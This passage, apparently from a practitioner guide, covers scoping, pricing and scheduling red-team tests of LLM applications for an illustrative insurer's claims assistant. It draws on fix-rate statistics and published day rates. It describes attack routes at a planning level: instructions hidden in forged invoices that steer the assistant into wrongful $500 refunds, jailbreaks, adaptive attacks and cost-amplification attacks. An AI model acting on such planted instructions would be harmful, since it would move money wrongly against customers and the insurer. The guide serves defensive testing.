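| An incident plan that staff have rehearsed | A short plan for accidents during the test is enough | Needed, since the test exercises the plan |
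| Few privileged accounts, with monitoring and strong login checks | Needed for the accounts the application uses | Needed across the whole company |
| Stable systems | Needed for tools, roles and permissions | Needed for live systems and newly installed security tools |
| Support from executives and agreement from lawyers | Needed | Needed |
| Willingness to expose gaps, and the ability to act on them | Needed | Needed |
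| An internal owner for the findings | Needed | Needed |

Bishop Fox also warns against testing while a company's security staff are overwhelmed by alerts. This would ruin a test of the defenders, because nobody could tell whether they had missed the intruder or had stopped reading alerts. It matters very little to the insurer, because a payment service that accepts the wrong customer number has the same flaw however overloaded the security team is.

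Bishop Fox says clients who aren't ready should start with a penetration test, a tabletop exercise (a meeting in which staff talk through an imagined attack) or a test of particular controls. If the client's problem is that no one owns the findings, a penetration test will only add more of them. A tabletop exercise is a better choice and takes less than an hour. The provider could tell the insurer's staff that it is Monday morning, the launch is on Thursday, and testers have just shown that a forged invoice gets a $500 refund in one attempt out of five, then ask what happens next. If the product manager and the security lead each wait for the other to answer, the insurer has learned that ownership of the findings is unclear before it pays for any testing.

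### How many weaknesses clients fix

The best figures on what happens after a test come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and so has an interest in alarming numbers, but gives its data to a research firm, the Cyentia Institute, for independent analysis. The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (Cyentia Institute, 2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. In tests of AI and LLM applications, 32% of findings were high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients had fixed only 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test.

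The share is rising. A year earlier it was 21%, the figure in Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025).

Cobalt's publicity presents the 38% alongside the 86% of high-risk findings that a typical organisation fixes, but the two figures are hard to compare. The 86% is for the median organisation, while the 38% appears to pool all the AI findings, so a few clients with many open flaws could pull it down. AI tests are also probably more recent on average, which would have given clients less time to fix flaws. The gap is probably real, since AI tests also come last when Cobalt compares types of test, but it may be smaller than these figures suggest.

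Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives a median of 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while companies often set a target of seven. Cyentia Institute also measures the half-life of these findings, which is the time an organisation takes to fix half of them. It is 10 days for the top performers and 249 days for the slowest tenth. If an organisation fixes a constant share of its open findings each day, the share still open after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. After 30 days, a top performer would have about 13% of its findings open, and one of the slowest would have 92%.

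These times cover every kind of test. The high-risk AI findings don't have a half-life yet because clients have fixed fewer than half of them.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes most of the low AI figure to flaws inside the models, which clients' security staff often can't fix. This is plausible for jailbreaks but less convincing for faulty permission checks, which a client can repair without touching the model. Ollman also suggests limiting the damage by cutting off a vulnerable model's access to data. Taking data or a tool away from the claims assistant removes something that customers use, and a security team usually can't order that without the system owner. Some of the unfixed flaws may therefore be ones that nobody with enough authority has dealt with, though Cobalt's figures can't show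 how many.

Executives may not know how slow their organisation's repairs are. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with only 15% of practitioners. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) calls this gap a governance failure. The executives and practitioners did not necessarily come from the same companies, so part of the gap could reflect real differences between employers. A provider should still ask an engineer, as well as the sponsor, the question about the last serious flaw.

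Cobalt, which sells continuous testing, also found that organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those that test for compliance or as needed. A company that can run such a programme probably already has developers available to fix the findings, and a client without them is unlikely to match that speed by buying more tests.

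A high fix rate can also flatter a client if it counts injections that merely happened to fail a quick retest.

### How the client's organisation can waste a test

Some clients want only a certificate. In Cobalt's survey, 40% of organisations tested mainly for compliance, which is a respectable reason to buy a test but gives no one much reason to want it to find problems. *Organization Matters* cites an engineer at an online retailer who said the company aimed to be second worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators might notice the worst. Another interviewee helped test a government chatbot by trying to make it repeat any of four or five thousand banned terms. The chatbot could pass that test and still have serious flaws unrelated to the list. The insurer could get an equally useless pass by testing the claims assistant for offensive language but not for errors with refunds.

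A client that mainly wants a certificate often asks when it will arrive before explaining what the product does. It may want to exclude the riskiest tool, or have no developer time planned for after the report. Asking for a short version of the report to show customers is normal, but asking the provider to omit an unfixed critical flaw from it is not. If the client only needs to reassure its customers, there may be cheaper ways to do so than a red-team engagement. One participant in *No Silver Bullet* recommended that a firm publish its own testing procedures on its website.

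A system owner who disputes every finding can do as much damage. Some disputes are useful, as the argument over Eurostar's chatbot showed, and an owner who asks what an attacker would gain from a rude reply is doing the job properly. But random output makes it easy for a determined owner to keep objecting. The owner can say that the attack worked only three times in twenty, that no real customer would write that prompt, or that the supplier is at fault.

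The provider can check how the owner is likely to handle findings by describing an invented one on the first call, such as a forged invoice that produced a $500 refund in three of twenty attempts. A good owner will ask what the payment service checked, or how much an attacker could take in a day. An owner who calls three in twenty a glitch will probably dismiss real findings too. The two sides should then agree on what counts as a successful attack before testing begins, and choose someone other than the owner, perhaps the sponsor, to settle disputes within a few days.

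Providers can also yield to pressure. An outsourced tester in *Organization Matters* recalled that on the fifth day of testing, their boss hinted that the defenders should win because it would save trouble later. A client that wants an honest result can ask who at the provider can lower severity ratings and whether the report will record any such changes.

The last common failure is when a security team buys a test of a product it doesn't control. The testers report to the security team, which passes the findings to a product team that has other priorities. *Organization Matters* gives several examples of this imbalance between testers and product teams. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. At a company with an app for trying on clothes and make-up, early results didn't meet Apple's app store requirements, and staff joked that the product director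 and the red team were always on opposing sides.

Late testing makes the imbalance worse. Eleven of the 17 interviewees said that red teaming came after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. The study shows how these problems happen, but it can't establish how common they are elsewhere, because all 17 interviewees worked in China, more than half had under a year's experience and only two worked for outside testing firms.

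The early sign is usually that nobody from the product team joins the call, and the security lead answers questions about repairs by promising to raise them with that team. Before signing anything, the provider can ask for something small that only the product team can supply, such as a second policyholder account in staging. If that takes three weeks and two reminders, a request to redesign the refund tool will take much longer. The best remedy is for the head of the product team to become the system owner, with a sponsor senior to both teams. If the client can't name an owner, it should defer the test until it can.

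## Estimating effort, price and calendar

Once the insurer has named a system owner and can supply the accounts, traces and staging copy, the provider can work out how long the test will take and what it will cost. A useful quote lists the person-days for each part of the inventory, then adds the time for work before and after the attacks.

### From inventory to person-days

The figures for the claims assistant are illustrative. Another provider might reach different ones, but should be able to explain them in the same way.

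| Work | Person-days | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 2 | Read the diagrams and code, agree goals, try every account |
| Retrieval and separation of customers' data | 4 | Try to reach one policyholder's records and notes from another's account |
| Planted documents | 3 | Hide instructions in invoices and letters, and follow them as far as the fraud agent |
| Refund tool | 5 | Try false claims, wrong payees, split claims and amounts over $500 |
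| Surrounding software | 4 | Attack the login, the web page, the API and the handler's screen |
| Report | 3 | Write up the evidence and go through it with the client |
| Retest | 2 | Repeat the successful attacks, with variations, after the fixes |
| Total | 23 | |

The refund tool gets the most time because it moves money and several controls have to work together. Five days would be too many if the payment service itself checks the customer, the claim and the limit. The testers can find that out by reading the code on the first day and, if it does, move a day or two to the planted documents.

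Results from past AI tests support spending four days on the surrounding software. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, about 10% of the findings from AI tests involve software that accepts the model's output without enough checks, which can let a reply run code on a handler's screen. SRLabs reports that the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested was usually an ordinary weakness.

Attacks take 16 of the 23 days, or two days for each of the eight routes from an attacker's input to a harmful outcome. That rate can be used as a rough check on later changes. If the insurer adds incoming e-mail and bank-detail changes, there will be fifteen routes, and attacks would take 30 days at the same rate. A provider whose quote stays the same after such a change probably didn't use the inventory.

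Analysis takes more of the effort when the client fears harmful content. Ofcom estimated that a fictional exercise, in which a large social media service tests a new chatbot for content about eating disorders, would take 143 person-days: 43 to prepare, 55 to run 10,000 prompts, 30 to analyse the replies and 15 to write the report. Somebody has to judge whether each doubtful reply is harmful, and one interviewee told Ofcom that reviewers reach a saturation point after about 20 hours. The estimate for the claims assistant needs no separate line for analysis, since the payment database shows whether a refund went out. If the insurer also wants to know how often the assistant gives customers false hope about a claim, the provider should add days for a claims handler to read replies.

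### What a smaller budget buys

At an assumed $1,500 a day, 23 days cost $34,500. The 20% margin that PTES recommends would add 4.6 days and bring the total to $41,400. This excludes the insurer's own staff time. If the engineering contact spends four days on the test, a claims handler two and the developers ten, that adds 16 days, as many as the testers spend attacking.

Suppose the insurer has only $20,000. That buys about 13 days. Scoping, the report and the retest still take seven, which leaves six for attacks instead of sixteen. In general,

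days of attacks = budget ÷ day rate − fixed overhead.

A budget 42% smaller therefore cuts the testing by about 60%. At $10,500 the client would pay for scoping, a report and a retest, but no attacks. The overhead isn't entirely fixed, because six days of attacks will probably produce fewer findings to write up, and a client that already has good diagrams can save some scoping time. But dropping the retest to gain two days would be a mistake for a client that has to show that its fixes work. The decision to proceed, narrow, defer or decline should settle what the insurer does with $20,000.

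### How many attempts a test needs

Part of each day goes on repetition, because an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Suppose it succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to *c*, the confidence the tester wants, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

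For a failure that occurs 1% of the time and a confidence of 95%, the answer is 298.1, which means 299 attempts.

| How often the failure occurs | Attempts for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 88 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

The bottom right-hand figure corrects the 10,000 prompts given in a guest article published by AI Verify Foundation. Running 10,000 prompts would give only about 63% confidence. The mistake is easy to make because 10,000 is 1/*p*, the average number of attempts needed to see the failure.

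Whether a rare failure matters depends on who triggers it. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and honest customers trigger a wrongful refund 0.01% of the time, it loses at most ten $500 refunds, or $5,000 a year, which doesn't justify a week of testing. A 0.01% chance of sending a customer a stranger's medical letter might justify it, although it would be better to have the software check the recipient.

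The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. Each attempt should therefore start in a fresh conversation with the same model and settings. The claims assistant keeps notes, so testers also have to clear them before each attempt. Otherwise the third attempt may fail because the assistant has recorded two suspicious requests, or succeed because an instruction from the first attempt is still in the notes.

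Attempts can also fail to be independent in less visible ways. According to the news digest Last Week in AI, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that sophisticated attackers got past the best-defended models about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time, and 44 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of success. But the same result would appear if half the attacks worked on the first attempt and the other half could never work, in which case attempts 11 to 44 would achieve nothing. For the same reason, 300 rewordings of one idea are much weaker evidence than 300 different ideas.

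Adaptive attackers break the assumption because they read each reply and change the next attack, so *p* rises. An attack that starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point with every revision has a 95% chance of succeeding by the 23rd attempt. An unrevised attack needs 299 attempts to reach the same chance. A provider that sends 299 fixed prompts and sees no failure has therefore learned very little about an adaptive attacker's chances.

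The formula still works for planning retests and estimating errors that ordinary customers will encounter. For attacks, the client should pay mainly for tester time and ask how often the testers will revise each attack.

When an attack works, the report should give its success rate. Forrester advises running prompts several times and reporting the risk as a probability. Estimating that probability takes more attempts than finding the flaw. Three successes in 20 attempts give an estimated rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Thirty successes in 200 narrow that range to roughly 10% to 21%. The extra 180 attempts are worth running if the insurer will compare the rate before and after a fix, but not if it has already decided to switch the tool off.

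### Model-usage costs

Every attempt uses tokens, the pieces of text that model suppliers charge for. *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, from the software consultancy Netguru, estimates about $630 for 12,600 automated attack prompts, assuming 5,000 tokens per prompt and $10 per million tokens. Such a run takes 2 hours 38 minutes. Packaged tools can cost more per prompt. The *Tumeryk Gen AI Security Studio (SaaS)* listing on AWS Marketplace includes a plan with 5 million tokens for $500 a month. That would cover 1,000 prompts at 5,000 tokens each, though the price includes the tool.

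Testing the claims assistant could take 10,240 messages, which would cost about $512 on Netguru's assumptions, or a third of a tester's day rate. AI Verify Foundation found that model costs did not appear significant in the Singapore pilot, and Ofcom left computing costs out of its estimate because they are unlikely to matter for most services.

Token costs start to matter when an agent calls the model many times for each message. If a claims assistant makes ten calls of 5,000 tokens to read an invoice, look up the policy and decide, 10,240 test messages cost $5,120. Very rare failures are also expensive to look for. Making 92,099 attempts on each of eight routes would cost about $36,800, even with only one call per attempt, which is more than the price of the entire engagement.

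The client usually pays for the application's own calls, because they go through its account with the supplier, while the provider pays for any model it uses to write attacks. The quote should list both costs. Some tests try to run up the bill. Bishop Fox's *AI & LLM Security Testing*, a service description, includes attacks that amplify costs or flood the application with oversized inputs. The insurer should cap spending on the staging account before testers try these.

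### Published prices

Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm publicly disclosed the full cost of a red-team exercise. Day rates are easier to find, because suppliers to governments often have to publish them.

The best price examples come from G-Cloud, the British government's marketplace for cloud services. *G Cloud 14* (January 2026), an unnamed supplier's rate card, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a conventional test by testers accredited by the industry body CREST at £1,200, and a red-team exercise at £1,800. Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (October 2025) lists lower rates of £1,000 to £1,350 a day for AI red teaming and £900 to £1,150 for a web application test, before VAT. AI work costs a third more than conventional testing at the first supplier and 11% to 17% more at Razorthorn.

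At these rates, the claims assistant's 23 days would cost between £23,000 and £36,800. The more expensive firm may be worth the difference if it finds more, but you can't tell that from its rate card. Razorthorn charges the same for AI red teaming as for an ordinary red team, so the AI label doesn't always raise the price.

Other suppliers' red-team rates fall within the same range. Bulletproof's *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024) lists a standard rate of £1,400 a day. QinetiQ (2024) charges £1,200 for a team member and £1,500 for a team leader. Its rates for penetration testing between April 2025 and March 2026 are £1,112 to £1,287.

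Prices have risen, so clients should check the date on any price list. In *G Cloud 14* (2024), the supplier that now charges £1,200 for a CREST test charged £1,000. Razorthorn Security (2024) priced AI red teaming from £950. According to the certification company Amtivo, a new version of the marketplace, G-Cloud 15, opened in August 2026, and buyers should ask for a supplier's card under that version.

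American public price lists are less helpful. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology publishes one vendor's maximum rates for application risk assessment, which are $117 to $162 an hour depending on the size of the organisation, or $936 to $1,296 for an eight-hour day. The $1,500 a day assumed for the claims assistant is somewhat higher, which seems reasonable for specialist attack work. CDW-G's *RFP 4350* (2024), a price list for the state of Mississippi, lists penetration tests at $38,300 to $200,000 across five size bands. It gives the same five prices for a password-strength assessment and a physical security inspection, so they look more like maximum prices than estimates of the work.

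### Published durations

Few published audits of LLM applications state how much effort they took. The best-documented example is a WhatsApp feature that sends a batch of messages to a model run by Meta and returns a summary, in a system that is supposed to keep the messages private even from Meta. Two firms reviewed it in 2025. NCC Group's review took 115 person-days, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues, eight of high severity.

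NCC Group's figure is five times the estimate for the claims assistant, but the two jobs have little in common. Trail of Bits assumed an attacker who works at Meta and can physically reach the machines. Most of its findings concern encryption keys, server set-up and proof that the right software is running, and none is a prompt injection. This makes 115 days a poor benchmark for an ordinary assistant. The Singapore pilot's 50 to 100 hours is also a poor benchmark, because most of that testing concerned accuracy. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* lists two other public AI reviews, of four and two person-weeks, but both date from 2023 and neither covered an LLM application.

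The audits are more useful for checking the retest estimate. Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes, in two visits a month apart. That is about 8% of the main effort if its 12 weeks are person-weeks of five days. NCC Group (2024) set aside five days for the retest and public report together in a 70-day review of another WhatsApp system, which had no LLM. The two days for retesting the claims assistant are a similar share, at 9% of the total. They may still be too few if many findings are injections that need dozens of replays each.

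### Fixed price or payment by the day

If an engagement takes longer than estimated, the provider pays for the extra days under a fixed price, and the client pays for them under a day rate. A fixed price therefore gives the provider a reason to stop once the results look respectable, while a day rate gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose that on the third day the testers discover that the claims assistant can change bank details, which nobody listed in the inventory. Testing this would take four more days. Under a daily contract, the insurer either pays another $6,000 or tells the testers to skip it. Under a fixed price, the provider can do the extra work unpaid, ask for more money, or quietly take four days from testing planted documents and the surrounding software, which the insurer might never notice. A fixed-price contract should therefore state the number of person-days, and the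 report should show how many the testers spent on each part.

Many published offers fall between the two. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing Document* (2026) bases charges on the days staff work, invoiced monthly. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026) describes risk assessments in packages of 5, 10 and 20 days at £975 a day, with the scope agreed beforehand and extra days at the same rate. This structure would also suit a test of an LLM application, because the client knows in advance the price of the package and of any extra days. CDW-G's Mississippi list sets no price for changes until someone has scoped them, when the client is in a poor position to bargain.

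Large buyers can agree a spending ceiling without committing to order any work. DLUHC, then the British government's housing department, had a penetration-testing contract on these terms from April 2024 to April 2026, with a ceiling of £1.5 million, and paid only for the work it commissioned. A client with a single product can also use a ceiling, paying by the day for up to 23 days and letting the sponsor approve five more if the testers explain how they would use them.

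For the claims assistant, a fixed price is reasonable if the inventory is complete and the provider has already logged in. If the insurer is still finding undocumented tools, a capped daily rate is fairer to both sides.

Quotes also differ in whether they include a retest. Snyk, a software security company, includes one at no extra cost, and Trail of Bits says one comes with every engagement. Bishop Fox makes it optional. A client comparing prices should add the price of a retest to any quote that leaves it out, and ask how many times the testers will replay each attack, because even a free retest isn't worth much if it tries each finding only once.

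### Counting back from the release date

The calendar for the claims assistant is much longer than the roughly two and a half weeks two testers would need for 23 person-days of work, because most of the time goes to waiting and repairs.

| Weeks before release | Work | Who has to be free |
|---|---|---|
| 14–13 | Scoping, quote and contract | Sponsor, system owner |
| 12–10 | Accounts, staging copy, fictional records, permissions | Engineering contact, lawyer |
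| 9–8 | Two testers attack for eight working days each | Engineering and halting contacts |
| 7 | Report and a call about the findings | System owner, developers |
| 6–2 | Fixes | Developers |
| 1 | Retest and release decision | System owner, sponsor |

The three weeks for access match Anthropic's target for processing a provider's two approvals, but Anthropic currently takes longer. If the provider doesn't need the approvals and the staging copy already exists, a week may be enough.

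The client should keep some time free early in the testing to discuss the plan. Bishop Fox reviews its test plan after about 10% of the fieldwork and sends it to the client for comment. For the claims assistant, that would be on the first or second day. Bishop Fox also sends weekly status reports and offers to go through critical findings before the final report. The insurer should accept such an offer, because if the testers prove a wrongful refund on their third day, the developers can start fixing it more than two weeks before the fixing period begins.

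The five weeks for fixes come from Cobalt's figures. Its clients took a median of 36 days to resolve high-risk AI findings in 2026, compared with 19 days in 2025. The share they resolved also rose, and Cobalt's Joe Brinkley argues that the slower median is a good sign, because clients have moved on from easy fixes to ones that need design changes. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if clients had simply become slower. The two years also may not be comparable, because Brinkley treats both figures as medians, while Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report*, where the 19 days first appeared, calls that figure a mean.

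Either way, the 36 days cover only the findings that clients fixed, and half of those took longer, so five weeks is optimistic for any particular flaw. At the start of week 6, the system owner should decide which fixes the developers can finish and which tools to switch off if those fixes aren't done in time. If this decision waits until the retest, every late fix will lead to an argument about the launch date.

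Company size also affects the calendar. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) gives a median of 61 days to resolve serious findings at organisations with more than 5,000 employees and 27 days at those with 100 or fewer. These figures cover all kinds of test. A large insurer should allow nearly nine weeks for fixes and make the first call about 18 weeks before release. The eight-person company with the booking assistant could probably make that call 13 weeks before release, if its one lead developer isn't also building the next version.

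### A test booked a week before launch

Many clients will read this calendar a week before launch. A short test can still prevent a serious failure if the client is willing to remove something from the launch, but it can't support a claim that the application is secure.

SRLabs tests configuration and identity before it tests the model. That order suits a rushed engagement because wrong settings and excessive permissions are quick to find, and a developer can often correct a setting the same day. Rehme, Piontek and Marx of SRLabs link such flaws to how quickly companies set up new AI assistants, sometimes in days or weeks. A client in this much of a hurry may well have them.

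For the claims assistant, one tester could spend Monday checking settings, service accounts and the separation between two customers, and Tuesday calling the payment service directly with the wrong name and amount. The tester would try forged invoices on Wednesday and test the handler's screen on Thursday. On Friday, the tester would retest the day's fixes and write two or three pages of notes. The tester would phone the developers with findings as they appear.

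| What the tester finds | What the insurer can still do |
|---|---|
| A debugging page left open | Close it and check again the same day |
| The assistant's account can open every policy | Limit the account, or launch without policy look-up |
| A refund goes to the wrong customer | Send every refund to a handler, or launch without refunds |
| Hidden text in an invoice changes the summary | Show handlers the original invoice, or stop reading uploads |
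| Nothing | Launch with a low refund limit and book a proper test |

Everything here depends on access. If the permission letter arrives on Wednesday, the insurer has bought a two-day test.

Some firms sell jobs of this size as a product. *25 Attack Cases. One LLM Application. Five Days*, a small provider's service page, offers one researcher, one application and a fixed price, with first findings in 48 hours. The provider's fuller assessment takes two to three weeks. The short version could show a customer that somebody has tested the product, but it provides weak statistical evidence. If all 25 cases pass and each counts as one independent attempt, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% on similar attempts.

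### When the model changes halfway through

Suppose the supplier replaces the model after the first week of testing, when the testers have covered four of the eight routes. Their finding that the payment service accepts the wrong customer number is still valid, but their injection results apply to a model that customers will never use.

The testers should first replay the attacks that worked. An attack that succeeded in six of twenty attempts on the old model and none of twenty on the new one has almost certainly become less effective, since at a true success rate of 30% the chance of twenty failures is under 0.1%. If it had succeeded only twice in twenty on the old model, twenty failures on the new one would be weak evidence, since at a true rate of 10% they would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

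Clean results lose more value than people expect when the model changes during testing. If testers planned 299 attempts on one route and the model changes after 150, the remaining 149 give only a 78% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts on the new model, instead of 95%. The two sets can't be combined because they test different systems. Running another 150 fixed prompts costs very little, but reworking the adaptive attacks is expensive. The testers tailored their best attacks to the old model's replies, so a failed replay may only mean that the attack needs revising again.

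For the claims assistant, two extra person-days would probably cover the replays and some revision on the four finished routes, and would cost $3,000. If the release date can't move, the insurer can take those days from the untested routes, or it can launch on the old model and ask the supplier to keep that model available. Launching on the old model is usually better, but only if the supplier will keep offering it after the launch. Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major change to a model, so an insurer that expects to switch within a month should wait and test the new model.

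## Choosing to proceed, narrow, defer or decline

Once the insurer has an inventory, an access list and a quote, it can proceed with the full test, narrow it to part of the application, defer it until something changes, or decline it and use another method. The provider has the same options, including turning the work down or telling the insurer to wait.

### Gates and matters of degree

A gate is a condition that must hold before testing starts, however good everything else looks. A useful engagement has four of them.

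| Gate | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful permission | People with authority over each system have signed, and the supplier's and host's terms allow the planned attacks | A project manager has e-mailed "go ahead" |
| Access to the parts that matter | Testers have already tried the accounts and seen a trace | The client promises accounts for the second week |
| A system owner who can act | A named person can switch off a tool or delay the release | The security team would "raise it" with the product team |
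| A competent, independent provider | The firm has tested similar applications, did not build this one and earns the same whatever it finds | The firm that wrote the system prompt offers to test it |

A generous budget can't make an unlawful test lawful, and even the best testers can't repair the application for a client with no owner.

Complexity, budget and time are matters of degree, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A small budget may be enough for a small application, and a client in a hurry can pay for two testers instead of one. A provider might, for example, look for at least two routes from an attacker's input to a harmful outcome, two days of attacks on each route it tests, and five weeks between the report and the release. These thresholds come from the invented estimate for the claims assistant, and nobody has checked whether they predict useful findings.

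A gate can also block testing of only part of an application. If the model supplier hasn't answered a question about jailbreaks, testers can leave jailbreaks out and still attack the payment service. An owner who can switch off the refund tool but can't delay the launch has enough authority for a test of that tool, but not for a test meant to decide whether to launch.

Some published advice sets far more than four gates. devansh lists more than 80 scoping questions and considers a client ready only if it can answer all of them. One is whether the client has the legal right to test the system, which belongs among the gates. Another is how much text the model can take in at once, which a tester can look up in a minute. The list is useful for an inventory, but requiring every answer would turn away clients for trivial reasons.

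The client has to judge whether a provider is competent, because an incompetent one won't admit it. Buyers had no recognised way to check until recently, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), which reports that CREST launched an accreditation in August for firms that test LLM systems. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence, and that the standard covers retrieval, memory, tools and downstream systems as well as the model. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, which makes sense because many serious flaws are in the software around the model. The scheme is only a few months old, so a good provider may not have joined yet.

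Singapore announced a similar scheme in May 2026 and planned to launch it by the third quarter, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes an accreditation that lasts 12 months and also covers a firm's finances and capacity. The foundation warns that using an accredited tester does not guarantee a safe system. Neither scheme can establish that a firm is independent of a particular client, so the insurer still has to ask whether the provider helped build the claims assistant or sells the filter it would be testing.

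### Why a total score misleads

A provider could instead score each of the seven conditions from 0 to 5, add the scores and accept any client with at least 21 points out of 35. The pass mark and the scores below are illustrative.

| Condition | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 5 | 3 |
| Access | 5 | 3 |
| System owner | 0 | 3 |
| Provider | 5 | 3 |
| Complexity | 5 | 3 |
| Budget | 5 | 3 |
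| Time | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 21 |

Client A has everything except somebody who can act on the report. Client B is mediocre throughout. For example, its permission covers only the main systems, and its owner is busy. Client A's total score is much higher.

A test reduces risk only if the testers find a flaw and the client fixes it. Suppose the testers have an 80% chance of finding client A's worst flaw, and A has a 5% chance of then fixing it. The chance of a repair is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. If the corresponding chances for client B are 50% and 70%, its chance of a repair is 35%. Client B scored nine points lower than A but is almost nine times as likely to end up safer.

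Giving the owner more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the owner's score counts double, A still leads by 30 points to 24. B moves ahead, by 33 to 30, only when the owner's score counts five times. At that weight the maximum is 55, and a client with no marks for permission and full marks for everything else would score 50 and get the best recommendation, even though the test may be illegal.

Multiplying scores is closer to how the conditions work, because a single zero makes the product zero. But the scores would be guesses, so the result would look far more exact than it was. Pass/fail gates give most of the same benefit with less false precision, since the provider only has to identify conditions that would score zero. Scores are still useful for choosing among clients that pass every gate, for example when three clients want the provider's only free fortnight.

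### A procedure for deciding

1. Look for something worth attacking. If the inventory has no route from an attacker's input to an outcome that would change the client's plans, decline and suggest tests the client can run itself. This comes first because it is cheap to answer and spares the client from arranging permissions for nothing.
2. Check the four gates for each route. If a gate is closed for some routes, drop those and carry on with the rest. If it is closed for all of them, defer if the client can open it by a stated date, and otherwise decline.
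3. Ask whether the design will last. If the developers expect to change the tools, roles or permissions before they could use the report, defer the attacks.
4. Rank the remaining routes by the harm they could cause, and give each one the days it needs until the money or the calendar runs out. If every route fits, proceed. If only the worst ones fit, narrow. If even the worst one doesn't fit, defer until the client has more money or time.
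5. Write down the choice, the reason and what would change it.

Step 4 does not divide the days evenly, because six days over eight routes would give each less than a day. The AI Security Institute summarises a paper from France's institute for evaluating AI that gives similar advice. The paper recommends that evaluators who are short of time, access or expertise first work out which results would matter to a decision.

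### Four cases

The figures come from the invented estimate of 23 person-days at $1,500 a day.

| | Claims assistant, fully funded | Claims assistant, $20,000 | Claims assistant, rewrite due, no owner | Information bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth attacking? | Yes, eight routes | Yes, eight routes | Yes, but the routes will change | No |
| Gates | All open | All open | Owner missing | All open |
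| Budget and time | $41,400 and 14 weeks | 13 days of work | Enough money, no firm release date | Any |
| Choice | Proceed | Narrow | Defer | Decline |
| What happens next | Full test, with a 20% margin | Test refunds and planted documents | Return on agreed dates | The insurer runs its own tests |

Proceeding is easy to justify when the engagement is fully funded, but the provider should recheck the gates the day before testing. The signed permission may name the wrong testers, or the owner may have moved to another product.

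With $20,000, the insurer has to leave something out. The refund tool and the planted documents should be tested together, because a forged invoice is one of the most likely ways to get a wrongful refund. The full estimate allows five days for the refund tool and three for the planted documents. A smaller scope should also save about a day of scoping and a day of report writing. The new plan therefore has one day of scoping, eight of attacks, two for the report and two for the retest, which makes 13 days and costs $19,500. It suits the insurer because each likely finding has an obvious response, such as launching without automatic refunds.

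The narrower test doesn't check whether customers' records are kept separate. If that worries the insurer more, it should test the separation instead and send every refund to a handler until it can afford another test. Whichever part is left out still needs some checking. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which sets the rules for firms that test British government systems, requires providers to look for other ways to assess critical components that the client excludes, such as checking their version numbers against known flaws. For the claims assistant, a developer could spend an hour logged in as two fictional policyholders in two browsers, trying to open one customer's letters from the other's account, which would catch the crudest version of the fault.

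The third case fails at two steps, since the insurer has no owner and plans to replace the design. "Come back when you're ready" would be poor advice, because nobody at the insurer has the job of getting ready. The provider should give conditions with dates, for example:

- By February 1, the sponsor names a system owner, who proves the point by switching off the refund tool in staging.
- By March 1, the developers settle the new tools, user roles and refund limit.
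- By March 15, the provider has working accounts, a sample trace and signed permission.
- On March 16, both sides hold a half-hour call and either book the test or cancel it.

The last date stops the provider from reserving testers for a client that has lost interest. It also gives the sponsor a reason to follow up on the other three.

The information bot passes every gate, and the insurer could easily afford to test it, but testers would have very little to find. The insurer mainly needs to know whether the answers are right. AI Verify Foundation's free Starter Kit is a step-by-step guide to testing applications for false answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The foundation's open-source tool, Project Moonshot, runs some of the tests.

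If the insurer uses a second model to mark the bot's answers, somebody should check the marking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The insurer might generate 300 questions from the help pages and have a claims handler mark 50 of the answers by hand. If the handler and the model disagree on more than five (again, an illustrative threshold), the insurer should fix the marking before trusting the other 250 marks. The guidance describes automated tests as a good baseline or screening tool and does not cover red-teaming, so a high score would not be evidence that the bot can resist an attacker.

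A provider that declines should also state what would reverse its decision. If the insurer later lets the bot look up a customer's policy, the inventory changes and the provider should reconsider.

### What providers say about turning work away

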